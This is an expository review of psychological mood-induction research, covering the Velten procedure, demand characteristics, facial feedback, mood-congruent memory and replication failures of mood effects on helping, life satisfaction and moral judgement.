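Psychologists call this pattern *mood congruity* and had usually explained it as an effect of mood on memory. Only six of the 26 students said their mood had changed, and their results looked much like those of comparable students who reported no change. Only one admitted to leaving out words she remembered. The students therefore seem to have remembered the matching words better, perhaps because someone playing a sad person dwells on *funeral* and passes over *sunshine*. Perrig and Perrig conclude that people know how moods work and can apply this knowledge without being in the mood. If so, a volunteer could produce a "hard to fake" memory effect without feeling sad or meaning to deceive.

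The effect was concentrated in the 14 students who mentioned mood congruity when asked what the experimenters expected. Among these, the happy simulators recalled 7.7 pleasant and 5.1 unpleasant words, and the sad simulators recalled 5.6 and 8.3. The other 12 students showed no significant preference. Knowledge of the hypothesis seems to have produced the result, but because the students were asked after the memory test, those who noticed that they had written down mostly gloomy words could have worked out the hypothesis from their own lists.

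A second experiment with 40 students produced larger differences. Students who acted happy during both learning and recall remembered 10.2 pleasant and 5.7 unpleasant words, and those who acted sad throughout remembered 4.9 and 9.5. When students switched roles before recall, the preference for pleasant or unpleasant words disappeared. Neither experiment included a group in a real induced mood, so they do not show that real inductions work this way. Still, the results show that researchers who use memory as proof of a mood need a simulator control for memory as well.

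Other objective measures have given the defenders less support than Clark hoped. Walsh had 85 students read 20 statements that were all elated, all depressed or all neutral, and compared how quickly they wrote numbers and copied symbols before and after. The groups who read depressing statements reported clear losses of vigour, and the elated groups did not, but the speed tests showed no differences. Walsh also cites an experiment by Rogers and Craighead that found no link between the emotional tone of such statements and bodily arousal.

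These failures are not decisive. Natale had found changes in writing speed with the complete sets of 60 statements, and Walsh acknowledged that 20 might be too few to slow anyone down. But the pattern is awkward for defenders of the procedure, because the same 20 statements changed questionnaire answers. Questionnaires may be more sensitive than speed tests, or they may make it easier for participants to produce the result they think the experimenter wants.

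### The people who do not respond

Clark's estimate that 30% to 50% of participants do not respond depends on how much change counts as a response. Di Fazio reports that 54% of participants responded in Teasdale and Taylor's experiment, which required a shift of at least 20 points on a 100-point scale of despondency, and that 70% responded in Teasdale and Russell's. Sutherland, Newman and Rachman required a smaller change, of 10%, and Walsh reports that 32% of their participants still did not reach it.

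Everyone in a depression group receives the same plain hint, and a third or more do not act on it, so the pressure to comply cannot be overwhelming. This seems to count against the critics, but the figures are also compatible with a mixed group in which some people feel the mood, others report it out of politeness, and the rest do neither. Orne had already remarked that a hint can be so obvious that people resist it.

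Clark was more worried about how non-responders affect the research. An experimenter who needs 40 sad people may have to test 60 or 80. If the experimenter drops everyone whose questionnaire score did not change, the remaining group contains people who are easily saddened and people who most readily give the expected answer. Any later finding about sadness applies only to this group. Selecting people with the questionnaire that is under suspicion could also make a compliance problem worse.

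Clark recommended music instead, because almost everyone responds to it. In the original musical procedure, however, participants chose pieces they thought could influence their mood, which hints at the study's purpose at least as strongly as a list of sentences does. Music has not always worked better, either. Di Fazio tested 120 people aged 20 to 74 with the statements alone or with statements and music, and adding the music made no difference.

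### Do the sentences matter?

In most of these experiments, people who read emotional sentences had also been asked to feel the emotion. The remaining controls separate the effect of the sentences from the effect of the request. In an *instruction-only control*, experimenters ask people to enter the mood but give them nothing to read. In a *placebo induction*, they make the same request but provide neutral sentences, so the task resembles the full procedure without the emotional content that is supposed to change mood.

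*Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* cites a 1991 experiment in which experimenters asked people to enter an anxious mood and, separately, a depressed one. Adding statements, music or both had no significant advantage over the instruction alone. Even people given only the instruction showed changes in behavioural measures of both moods, as well as in questionnaire scores.

This result does not show that the moods were false, even though the instruction is a demand characteristic and did as well as the whole procedure. People who try to become sad can think of a dead relative or a recent quarrel, which may sadden them more than a stranger's sentences. Clark had made a similar argument some years earlier. Cognitive therapists were citing the Velten procedure as proof that depressing thoughts cause depression, and Clark objected that nobody knew how participants were changing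 their moods. They might be using the statements only as a description of the mood to aim for.

With 15 people per condition, the 1991 experiment could also detect only a large benefit from the statements. Two groups of that size have to show a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation for it to be significant. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference has to be about one standard deviation.

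Finegan and Seligman (1995), in *In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure*, answered with a placebo induction. Their participants read Velten's neutral sentences with an instruction to feel either a positive or a negative mood. If the instruction produced the effect, through real feeling or compliance, the two placebo groups should have differed. They did not differ from each other or from a group that read the neutral sentences in the ordinary way. Only Velten's elation and depression statements produced differences in depression, anxiety and hostility. A second study ruled out two alternative explanations, and Finegan and Seligman concluded that the procedure's effects are genuine.

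This result is the strongest evidence in the dispute against the claim that people merely report the requested mood. The placebo groups were clearly asked for a mood and given the same questionnaire, but they didn't report that mood. Yet the result seems to contradict the instruction-only experiment, in which a request was enough to produce the reported mood.

The most likely explanation is that the neutral sentences have an effect themselves. Someone who is asked to feel sad and given a few quiet minutes can search for sad memories, but reading one fact after another about Utah leaves little attention for this. The neutral sentences may also act as a hint, because a volunteer who is asked to feel miserable and then reads about geography could reasonably conclude that the experimenter doesn't expect much misery. If so, the placebo induction weakens demand as well as removing the active material,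 and comparing it with the real induction doesn't cleanly separate the two effects.

Walsh varied how believable the statements were. A separate group of 62 students had rated all the elated and depressed statements for believability. Some participants then read the 20 most believable statements of a set, and others read the 20 least believable. Everyone received identical instructions, and people in different conditions sat in the same room. Depression scores rose by 6.5 points among those who read believable depressed statements and by 4.3 among those who read unbelievable ones, while they fell by 3.5 in the neutral group. On most measures, the effects of believable and unbelievable statements did not differ significantly. The exception was relaxation, which the unbelievable statements reduced more.

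If people become sad because they briefly accept a sad thought as true, believable thoughts should work better. Walsh's experiment did not detect this benefit, which Walsh regarded as consistent with a demand explanation. But the students may have become sad without believing the statements, as people do when they weep at a novel, because the instructions only asked them to feel as someone who believed the statement would feel. With only about 17 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit of belief.

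The Lund team returned to the question in 2019 with far more participants. They preregistered the prediction that the statements would do no better than closing one's eyes. In the sad condition, sadness rose by 0.29 points more among people who closed their eyes than among people who read the statements. The 95% confidence interval for that gap, calculated from the published averages and tests, runs from 0.02 points in favour of the statements to 0.60 in favour of closed eyes. These data nearly rule out the possibility that the statements made people sadder, on average, than closing their eyes would have. The data are more compatible with an effect on cheerfulness, where the statements had an advantage of 0.09 points and the interval extends to 0.28 in their favour.

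The Lund team had no group that received only the instruction, without film or music. Every participant also knew which mood to aim for, so the experiment compares two ways of following a request and cannot show whether the answers were sincere.

The team tried to measure insincerity. Before the induction, participants completed a 16-item scale that detects people who describe themselves too favourably, for instance by claiming always to eat healthily. High scorers reported more cheerfulness throughout, but adjusting for this did not remove the effects of the inductions. However, the scale probably detects the wrong kind of dishonesty. It identifies people who want to look good, and they have a reason to deny being sad. It could miss a good subject in the sad group, who has a reason to exaggerate sadness but may be candid about eating badly.

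### Where the dispute stands

Di Fazio cites a 1986 review of 46 experiments. The review accepted Clark's finding that readers of depressing statements consistently report lower moods than readers of elated ones, but found the evidence inconsistent on both how well the procedure works and how much demand characteristics contribute.

The later experiments suggest that many participants do enter the mood, by whatever means they find, and that the sentences are one aid among several. Finegan and Seligman's placebo groups received the request and did not respond, so participants are probably doing more than supplying the requested answer. The Lund team's online participants became at least as sad with their eyes closed, so the sentences probably have no special power over mood. Some of the reported change is probably still compliance. Of these controls, only Polivy and Doyle's counter-instruction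 gives even a rough idea of how much, and the estimate of one half rests on assumptions that nobody has tested.

A better estimate would require an experiment that varies the sentences and the request independently. One group would read depressing statements with the usual request, and another would read them for a believable unrelated purpose, such as judging their grammar. Two more groups would receive the request, one with neutral sentences and one with nothing to read. The hidden-purpose group matters most, because its members would have little reason to act sad. Westermann and colleagues' comparison across studies suggests that they would still become somewhat sadder, though less than people who know the aim. The experimenter would have to measure this without a second mood questionnaire, which would give the purpose away.

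## How strong are demand effects, and can they create real feelings?

The Velten experiments gave only a rough idea of how far people's answers follow the experimenter's expectations. Researchers have measured this directly in other kinds of experiment by telling some participants the hypothesis, telling others nothing or the opposite, and comparing the results.

### Telling people the hypothesis

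*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect by psychologists' usual standards. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.31, so the average is fairly certain.

The effects behind that average differ a great deal. True effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.28, and within studies with one of 0.18. The two combine as follows:

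√(0.28² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.33

In a bell curve, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the average. Allowing for some uncertainty in the average, a new effect of the same kind could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from -0.46 to 0.89. This range is the *prediction interval*, and it matters more than the confidence interval when planning an experiment. If the bell curve fits reasonably well, about a quarter of true effects are negative, meaning that people told the hypothesis move away from it.

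Suppose that demand adds to a treatment's real effect. A demand effect of 0.5 will make a treatment that does nothing appear to have an effect of 0.5, and a demand effect of -0.4 will hide a real effect of 0.4. A real effect of 0.8 would look like 1.3 with the first demand effect and 0.4 with the second. Both demand effects lie inside the prediction interval, and an experimenter usually can't tell which applies.

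Subtracting the average demand effect of 0.21 from the average induction effect of 1.32 does not give the real change in mood, because the 52 studies behind the 0.21 manipulated different cues. They tested the effect of stating the hypothesis explicitly, and participants in the comparison groups may already have guessed some of it. A mood induction also gives less explicit hints, and often a direct request to feel sad. The studies measured other outcomes too, and a rating of one's own mood may be unusually easy to shift. If expectation supplied half of the average induction effect, as it roughly seemed to in the Velten experiment with the counter-instruction, its share would be 0.66, which is about three times the meta-analytic average but still within the prediction interval.

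### Experiments in which demand did little

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) found no demand effect in three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people. One experiment used a dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Another asked for judgements about a moral dilemma in a short story, and the third tried to change attitudes towards a social group. In each experiment, some participants were told the hypothesis. This changed what they believed the study was about, but it did not detectably change their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

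Economists have come to a similar view. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested a worst case, in which an ill-intentioned researcher pushes participants' responses up in one condition and down in the other. In four classic comparisons, with participants from a laboratory and two online platforms, this never removed or reversed a real difference. In the larger online samples, it did sometimes produce a difference where there should have been none.

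People respond much more when researchers ask them for something. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour by choosing more, or less, than they normally would. Their online appendix reports that asking people to give more in the dictator game raised gifts by 0.51 standard deviations among 266 people, compared with choices made without such pressure. Of these people, 180 complied, 7 did the opposite and 79 apparently did neither. In a risk-taking task, 146 of 247 people complied and 16 defied the request.

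The Velten procedure asks people to feel a mood, which is closer to asking for a favour than to announcing a hypothesis. The null results of 2025 are therefore more reassuring about a sad film shown without comment than about the Velten procedure. Even for the film they are indirect evidence, because none of the three tasks asked people how they felt at that moment. Someone who would not give away more money to please a researcher might still tick "sad" instead of "slightly sad".

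### Awareness, motivation and strategy

Corneille and Lush propose a framework that helps explain why demand effects vary so much. It begins with what participants believe about the hypothesis. Some have identified it correctly, others are mistaken, and a few may have no idea, although Corneille and Lush doubt that anyone is ever completely free of expectations. Those who think they know the hypothesis may want to comply with it or resist it, perhaps to assert their independence.

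These possibilities can cancel out or reinforce each other. A volunteer who knows that a film is meant to cause sadness and wants to help will raise the average sadness score, while one who resents being manipulated will lower it. A helpful volunteer who wrongly thinks the study is about staying calm under pressure will also lower it. An uncooperative volunteer with the same mistaken idea may try not to stay calm and unintentionally support the real hypothesis.

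Researchers often try to identify participants who know the hypothesis by asking them afterwards what they thought the study was about. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), Nichols and Maner told people the hypothesis at the start and found that they tended to confirm it, depending partly on their attitude to the experiment and the experimenter. None of them admitted knowing the hypothesis when an interviewer asked later. People who scored high on a scale of social desirability, the wish to look good, were less likely to confirm the hypothesis. This gives further reason to doubt that such scales, which the Lund team used in its mood experiment, can identify people who are trying to please the researcher.

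The last part of the framework concerns how participants produce the response, and Corneille and Lush distinguish three strategies:

- *Faking* means giving a response without having the experience. Someone can claim to be anxious, or bite their tongue to make a measure of skin sweating rise.
- *Imagining* means deliberately producing a real experience. People who watch a horror film know that nobody is in danger and are frightened anyway.
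- *Phenomenological control* also produces a real experience, but without the person noticing that they are producing it. The experience seems to happen by itself.

Phenomenological control is the least familiar of these. Researchers know it mainly from hypnosis, where someone told that their arm is too heavy to lift may find that it won't move. It doesn't require a hypnotist or a trance. People differ in how readily they respond to such suggestions, and these differences can remain stable for as long as 25 years. Corneille and Lush avoid the word "suggestibility" because it makes responsive people sound gullible.

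They also describe a 1966 experiment in which people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. In follow-up interviews, about 30% of participants said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. The forced choice had suggested a taste, and some people seem to have experienced it rather than just reported it out of politeness.

### The rubber hand illusion

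Corneille and Lush apply the same reasoning to the rubber hand illusion, which psychologists usually explain differently. A participant hides one hand in a box and looks at a rubber hand nearby. The experimenter strokes both hands with brushes at the same time and in the same places. Many people report feeling the touch on the rubber hand, and say that the rubber hand seems to be their own. The usual explanation is that the brain combines the sight of one brush with the feel of the other and attributes both to the rubber hand.

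The standard control for the rubber hand illusion is to stroke the real and fake hands out of time with each other, which weakens the reported illusion. But participants expect different things in the two conditions, so the comparison is not fair. Researchers described the procedure to people who had never been through it and asked what they would expect to feel. The predictions followed the same pattern as real participants' reports. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* extends the objection to measures that do not ask directly about the illusion, such as where people feel their hidden hand is. These measures are harder to fake, but they do not rule out a real experience produced by expectation.

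If phenomenological control contributes to the rubber hand illusion, people who respond strongly to imaginative suggestions should experience the illusion more strongly. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror touch synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, by Lush and colleagues, reported such a relationship but acknowledged that the evidence was correlational. Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* and argued that they fit an illusion produced mainly by combining information from the senses. Lush and Seth (2022) replied that phenomenological control probably accounts for at least part of what people report. The two explanations are compatible, since expectation could strengthen an illusion that has another source, and the dispute is largely about how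 much each contributes.

The source of a person's emotional state may not matter to a researcher who only wants to induce it. Volunteers who make themselves sad because the situation calls for it are still sad, and could be useful in a study of how sadness affects memory. But their sadness does not show how the procedure worked, as Clark objected about the Velten statements. The result may also not carry over to ordinary life. Corneille and Lush give the example of a toilet paper brand that people come to like in the laboratory after seeing it alongside puppies. Pedestrians who pass the same pairing on a billboard may not think they are expected to like the brand.

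### Does smiling make people happy?

Research on facial feedback offers a test with emotions instead of hands. The *facial feedback hypothesis* is that people's facial expressions influence what they feel, so that smiling makes them happier. Early experimenters told people to pose an expression, which made it easy to guess the purpose. In 1988 Strack, Martin and Stepper avoided this by telling participants that the study was about how people with physical impairments write with their mouths, as *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* recounts. Some held a pen between their teeth, which pulls the face into something like a smile, and others held it with their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen between their teeth reported being more amused by cartoons. Because they presumably didn't know that they were smiling, the result seemed to rule out demand effects.

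In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 people. According to *Kinds of Replication*, the two groups' average ratings differed by only 0.03. Strack pointed out that the new experiments had openly filmed participants, which might have made them self-conscious and interfered with their feelings. Noah, Schul and Mayo tested this and found that the pen had an effect only when people did not know of a camera. But in *Face and Feeling*, Coles (2020) considers the evidence weak, because the test of whether the camera made a difference just missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.051). An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature* (Coles, 2017), found a small average effect of 0.20 across 286 results from many kinds of facial feedback experiments. Studies that openly filmed people had effects of about the same size as the others.

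Supporters and critics of the hypothesis, including Strack, then designed an experiment together. Coles, March and colleagues (2022) collected data from 3,878 people in 19 countries for *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*. Participants either copied photographs of smiling actors, moved particular facial muscles as instructed, or held a pen in their mouths. Everyone also held a neutral expression for comparison, and half the participants saw pleasant pictures while posing. On a happiness scale with a range of six points, copying a smile raised ratings by 0.49 points, moving the muscles by 0.40, and holding the pen by 0.04. The data were roughly six to nine times as likely if holding the pen had no effect as if it had one.

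The task that best concealed its purpose was thus the one that failed. That would be expected if demand produced the effect, but the researchers had tried to rule this out. Their main analysis excluded everyone who showed any awareness of the hypothesis (46% of the sample), as well as people who failed other checks, leaving only 1,504 participants. This criterion is strict, but it relies on what people said afterwards, and Nichols and Maner's participants had concealed what they knew.

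Another explanation is physical. In Medical Xpress' *Study shows that a posed smile can improve mood* (2022), Coles suggests that holding a pen may make people clench their teeth, which they don't usually do when they smile. Consistent with this, people in the experiment felt slightly less happy after holding the pen in their teeth than after an unrelated filler task, so the posture may be unpleasant. The pen may still influence other judgements. In *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, people with a pen between their teeth rated photographs of happy faces more positively, but not neutral or angry ones.

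A more direct test is to change what participants expect. Coles, Frohlich and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of demand characteristics on the facial feedback effect*, told 250 students that the study was about how small movements affect the skin, and attached electrodes to their hands. They also told one group that they wanted to prove that posing an expression causes the emotion, told another that they wanted to prove it doesn't, and told a control group nothing about emotion. Everyone then smiled, scowled and kept a neutral face for five seconds each. The standardised effect of posing was 1.19 in the group told that it works, 0.92 in the control group and 0.51 in the group told that it doesn't.

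Coles, Frohlich and colleagues conclude that demand changes the effect but cannot fully explain it. If people had only been reporting what the researchers wanted, the last group, who were told that smiling does nothing, should have reported no change. That argument is convincing against faking but weaker against imagining or phenomenological control, because participants may act on their own expectations as well as the experimenter's. At the end, interviewers rated each student's belief in facial feedback from 0 to 4. The group averages were 2.84, 2.31 and 1.34, so even students in the last group often suspected that smiling has an effect.

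The three groups' effects lie almost on a straight line when plotted against these beliefs, and extending the line to a belief of zero gives an effect of about -0.1. On these figures alone, expectation could account for the whole effect, but three averages are a poor basis for extending a line. The causation may also run the other way, since students who noticed that they felt happier while smiling had a good reason to start believing that smiling has this effect.

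An early version of the expanded study, *Demand characteristics moderate, but do not fully account for, the effects*, added experiments with 192 and 131 students, so the work covered both the United States and Kenya. The published version includes six experiments with 995 people in 29 countries. The hypothesis participants heard and their own beliefs both changed the size of the effect, but neither fully accounted for it.

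## Which effects of induced mood on behaviour have replicated?

A study of how mood affects memory, helping or judgement claims that its procedure changes people's mood and that people in the changed mood behave differently. Other researchers can test these two claims separately.

Judged by self-report, the first claim replicates well. The second has a much poorer record, and some simple arithmetic shows one reason. Suppose an induction shifts mood by 1.32 standard deviations, the average that Joseph and colleagues found, and each standard deviation of mood shifts some later behaviour by 0.2. The downstream effect is then:

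1.32 × 0.2 ≈ 0.26

A researcher needs about 10 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in mood, but about 225 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the change in behaviour. The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, but a study easily large enough for its manipulation check can be far too small for its main question.

If mood ratings change but behaviour does not, the mood may not affect that behaviour, or some participants may have reported the mood without feeling it.

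### Mood and memory

Two effects of mood on memory have similar names but very different replication records. *Mood-dependent retrieval* means that people remember something better when they are in the same mood as when they learned it, whatever it was about. *Mood congruity* means that people remember material better when its content matches their mood. Perrig and Perrig's students produced this second pattern by acting as if they were in a mood.

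Gordon Bower of Stanford University made mood-dependent retrieval famous and later cast doubt on it. *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval* (Bower and Mayer, 1985) describes his group's first three experiments on it, published in 1978. In two of them, each volunteer learned one list of words, and being in the same mood at recall made no difference. In the third, each volunteer learned one list while happy and another while sad. Volunteers recalled 70% of the words when their mood matched their mood during learning, and 46% when it did not. The researchers concluded that a matching mood helps recall when memories compete, as they usually do in everyday life.

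Several other groups then reported the effect with two lists, but two unpublished attempts failed, and Bower and Mayer repeated the experiment. They hypnotised 48 students, had each recall a happy or sad event, and read them 16 words to learn. Most of the students then switched to the opposite mood for a second list. After a ten-minute break, the students re-entered hypnosis, recalled another happy or sad event, and tried to remember both lists.

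The induction worked, with students rating the intensity of their moods at about 6 on a 10-point scale. Those who experienced both moods rated how similar their final mood was to each, from 1 (very different) to 7 (identical). They gave the matching mood 5.0 and the other 2.0. But they recalled words learned in the matching mood at nearly the same rate as the rest (58% versus about 56%, averaging the published figures for these students).

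Bower and Mayer scored memory in at least six ways, and one measure showed a significant effect in the expected direction. Along with correct words, it included words that students had assigned to the wrong list and even words from neither list. Bower and Mayer called this measure suspect and reported a failure, but less candid researchers could have presented the same data as a success. If six measures were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 26%. These measures overlapped, so the true figure was lower, but researchers free to choose among them would still find false effects more than 5% of the time.

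Bower and Mayer, who called mood-dependent retrieval an "evanescent will-o'-the-wisp", had no good explanation for the discrepancy. They had changed the task that filled the break and about half the words. Half of the original volunteers had been mental health professionals in a long-running hypnosis workshop led by Stephen Gilligan, the student who ran the 1978 experiment. Those volunteers may have felt the moods more intensely or been more willing to give Gilligan the expected result. Neither possibility would explain why other laboratories had found the effect with ordinary volunteers. Gilligan had thrown away the original records, so Bower and Mayer could not check them for coding errors.

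Ucros's 1989 meta-analysis of research published between 1975 and 1985 found stronger effects in studies that used real-life events instead of word lists, compared happy moods with sad ones instead of neutral ones, paid their volunteers, and had smaller samples. The link with sample size is a common sign of publication bias, since small studies need large observed effects to reach statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. But researchers may also induce moods more carefully in small studies. Ucros could not decide whether the pattern reflected more realistic experiments or participants who were more sensitive to demand.

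Mood-dependent retrieval has not replicated reliably as a general effect, though it may well exist under particular conditions. Revelle and Loftus, in *The Implications of Arousal Effects for the Study of Affect and Memory*, describe the record as "now you see it, now you don't" and suspect that differences in arousal, which experimenters seldom measured, explain some of the confusion.

Mood congruity has replicated better than mood-dependent retrieval. It was strong in the experiment that failed to show mood-dependent retrieval, where students learned pleasant words better when happy and unpleasant words better when sad. Bower and Mayer argued that demand was an unlikely cause because they had not expected this result. But participants can expect mood congruity even if the experimenter does not, as many of Perrig and Perrig's students did, which weakens this argument.

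Later attempts also gave mixed results. In *A New Test of Music Mood Induction and Mood Congruent Memory*, Nguyen and Scharff (2003) tried to reproduce a well-known finding that Teasdale and Russell had obtained with the Velten procedure. Nguyen and Scharff turned statements like Velten's into song lyrics and set them to classical music. Only the sad version changed mood, so the happy version could not test the memory effect. People in the sad group tended to recognise negative personality words better, but the control group also showed signs of mood congruity.

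Mood congruity may result partly from participants' efforts to maintain a mood. Parrott and Hertel (1999), in *Research Methods in Cognition and Emotion*, describe an experiment in which Parrott and Sabini played people emotional music without the usual request to cooperate, and the participants recalled memories that went against their mood. In another experiment, however, Parrott told people to stop maintaining their mood, and they still recalled memories that matched it. Mood congruity is therefore the more credible of the two memory effects, but much of its support comes from small experiments that did not rule out role-playing.

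### A coin in a telephone booth

Alice Isen pioneered experimental mood research, which in the mid-1970s was mostly about helping, as Schwarz and Clore recall in *Mood as Information* (2003). Its best-known study is *Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* (1972), in which Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers but not others. As each caller walked away, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

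A difference of 83 percentage points in helping from a ten-cent coin is unusually large, and it rests on only 41 people. Isen and Levin did not measure these people's mood, but inferred from their helping that the coin had cheered them up. Finding a coin might increase helping in other ways, for instance by making people feel lucky or indebted.

Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) repeated the telephone study, and neither pair found a reliable effect of the dime. Levin and Isen (1975) did find an effect when the help was posting a stamped letter that someone had apparently left in the booth. All of these studies were small by current standards, and no large replication of the original seems to exist. The idea that cheerful people are more helpful does not depend on this one study, but the original study's famous figures are a poor guide to how much mood affects helping.

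### Sunshine and life satisfaction

Schwarz and Clore proposed that people use their mood as information. In their account, people who are asked how satisfied they are with life consult how they feel at that moment, and may treat a passing mood as a judgement of their life. They would disregard the mood if they noticed that it had another source.

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) tested twice whether mood affects how people judge their lives. The first experiment put 61 undergraduates in a small, dark, soundproofed room, supposedly to study memory for sounds. The experimenters told some that the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed, others that it had made earlier participants elated, and the rest nothing about its effects. While waiting for the memory test, everyone described a happy or sad event from their lives, supposedly to help develop a questionnaire.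 Those who described a sad event then rated their lives as less satisfying, unless they could blame the room for how they felt.

In the second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 students on sunny or rainy days. She did not mention the weather to some, asked others about it in passing, and told the rest that the study was about how weather affects mood. Students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but only if she had not drawn their attention to the weather.

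Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, gives the difference in students' life satisfaction between sunny and rainy days as 1.7 points on a 10-point scale. By comparison, people who married in the past year and people who were widowed differ by about 1.5 points. The 1.7 points is about one standard deviation of the students' answers, which is hard to believe if the weather acts through mood. Even if life satisfaction moved by one standard deviation for each standard deviation of mood, the weather would have to shift mood as much as a strong laboratory induction does, and Simonsohn points to evidence that its real effect on mood is tiny.

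The study also used only two sunny and two rainy days. Anything else that differed between those four days, such as an approaching exam, could look like an effect of the weather, and interviewing more students on the same days would not fix this. The interviewers could also see the weather, and afterwards told the researchers that people are "obviously" happier when it is sunny. Their expectations could have influenced the students' answers, although this would not easily explain why the difference vanished once someone mentioned the weather.

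Much larger surveys found nothing comparable. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to about 90,000 answers in an Australian household survey. They reported robust evidence that daily weather matters, about as much as acquiring a mild disability, while Simonsohn describes the effect as basically zero. These descriptions are closer than they seem, because even a very small effect can be statistically reliable in a sample that large. Lucas and Lawless found no effect among about a million Americans, including on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

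Schwarz objected that the 1983 telephone study was about misattributed mood, and that these surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the surveys do not refute the theory of mood as information. But the surveys do show that the weather does not reliably change how satisfied people say they are, so the telephone study no longer provides much support for the theory.

A better test is to change mood directly and then ask about life satisfaction. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap et al., 2017) reported nine studies that did this with larger samples. The effects were inconsistent and mostly small. Mood may therefore influence how people rate their lives, but probably much less than the original experiments suggested.

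### A bitter drink and moral judgement

The clearest case where an induction worked but its effect on judgement failed to replicate involves disgust, which is an emotion rather than a mood. In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge six short stories, including one about a man who eats his dead dog and one about a politician who takes bribes. Those who had the bitter drink judged the behaviour more harshly than those who had water (by 1.09 standard deviations) or punch (by 1.22).

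*Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust. The average effect size on moral judgment was 0.11, with signs of publication bias. Correcting for that bias reduced it to -0.01. But the effect was strongest in studies that used tastes or smells, so defenders of the effect could argue that the other studies had induced the wrong kind of disgust.

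In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues tested whether a bitter drink like the one in the original study makes people's moral judgments harsher. They combined 11 replications from the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. The drink disgusted people as intended, with an average rating of 5.84 on a 7-point scale of disgust, compared with 1.36 for water. However, average ratings of moral wrongness on a scale from 0 to 100 differed little: 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch.

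Judgements after the bitter drink and after water differed by about 0.10 standard deviations. The difference was statistically significant in some of Ghelfi and colleagues' analyses, but disgust explains it poorly, because people judged slightly more harshly after a pleasant sweet drink. If there is an effect, it may come from drinking something with a flavour. Without the sweet drink as a comparison, the small difference from water might have been mistaken for weak evidence that disgust makes judgements harsher.

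Participants who guessed the hypothesis did not give the expected answers either. Of the participants whose guesses the researchers could code, 42% had at least partly worked out the purpose. They judged slightly more leniently after the bitter drink than after water, but the difference was not significant. Those with no idea of the purpose judged 4.5 points more harshly after the bitter drink than after water, but they were just as harsh after the punch. Rating the drinks may have given some participants the idea, since they stated their guesses only afterwards.

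The original study shows how small samples lead to exaggerated effects. It compared 15 people who had the bitter drink with 21 who had water. Groups of that size must differ by about 0.69 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect were 0.11 standard deviations, any significant result in the predicted direction would overstate it at least sixfold. When journals publish mainly significant results, readers see these overestimates but miss the many studies that found little.

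Even the replication was too small to settle whether a tiny effect exists. With about 380 people in the bitter group and 370 in the water group, it had roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. It does rule out an effect anywhere near the original one. Ghelfi and colleagues also calculated that, for the bitter drink and water, the 2011 study would have had a one in three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.53. The effect they found was significantly smaller than that, so the 2011 study was too small to provide useful evidence about an effect of this size.

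The evidence about political views is less complete. Among the 19 conservatives in the original study, the bitter drink had a very large effect (an effect size of 2.21). The replications found no sign that conservatives were especially sensitive, but only five replications had enough conservatives for a separate comparison, with 142 people in total.

### Inductions that supply more than a mood

An induction can also change behaviour without changing mood. Parrott and Hertel point out that some of Velten's gloomy sentences describe poor thinking. If people do badly on a test after reading them, the cause may be sadness, or the sentences may have suggested that they would do badly. Seibert and Ellis removed these sentences and asked people to say whatever came to mind after reading each of the others. They then measured mind-wandering, which the new instruction may have encouraged.

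Memory research is especially vulnerable to this problem. Someone who has spent ten minutes describing a bereavement has sad material in mind, and may recall other sad events because one memory leads to another. Asking about mood can add another cue. Parrott and Hertel suggest that music may simply make people more or less aroused, and that people interpret this as happiness or sadness only when a questionnaire asks how they feel. The questionnaire meant to check the induced mood would then be helping to create it.

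Schwarz and Clore's soundproofed-room experiment helps separate the effect of sad feelings from the effect of sad thoughts. Everyone in the sad group had been thinking about a sad event, including those who could blame the room for their feelings. If sad thoughts alone had lowered life satisfaction, being able to blame the room should have made no difference. It reduced the effect, which suggests that the feeling itself mattered. However, the 61 participants were split across six conditions, so each group had only about ten people.

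Parrott and Hertel also recommend simpler precautions. Researchers can repeat an experiment with a different induction, so that the sentences or memories used in one cannot explain both results. They can conceal the purpose and choose an induction whose content has little to do with the task that follows. They can also move the mood questionnaire to the end to avoid drawing attention to mood before the task, but the mood may have faded by then.

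## How are the human procedures translated into prompts?

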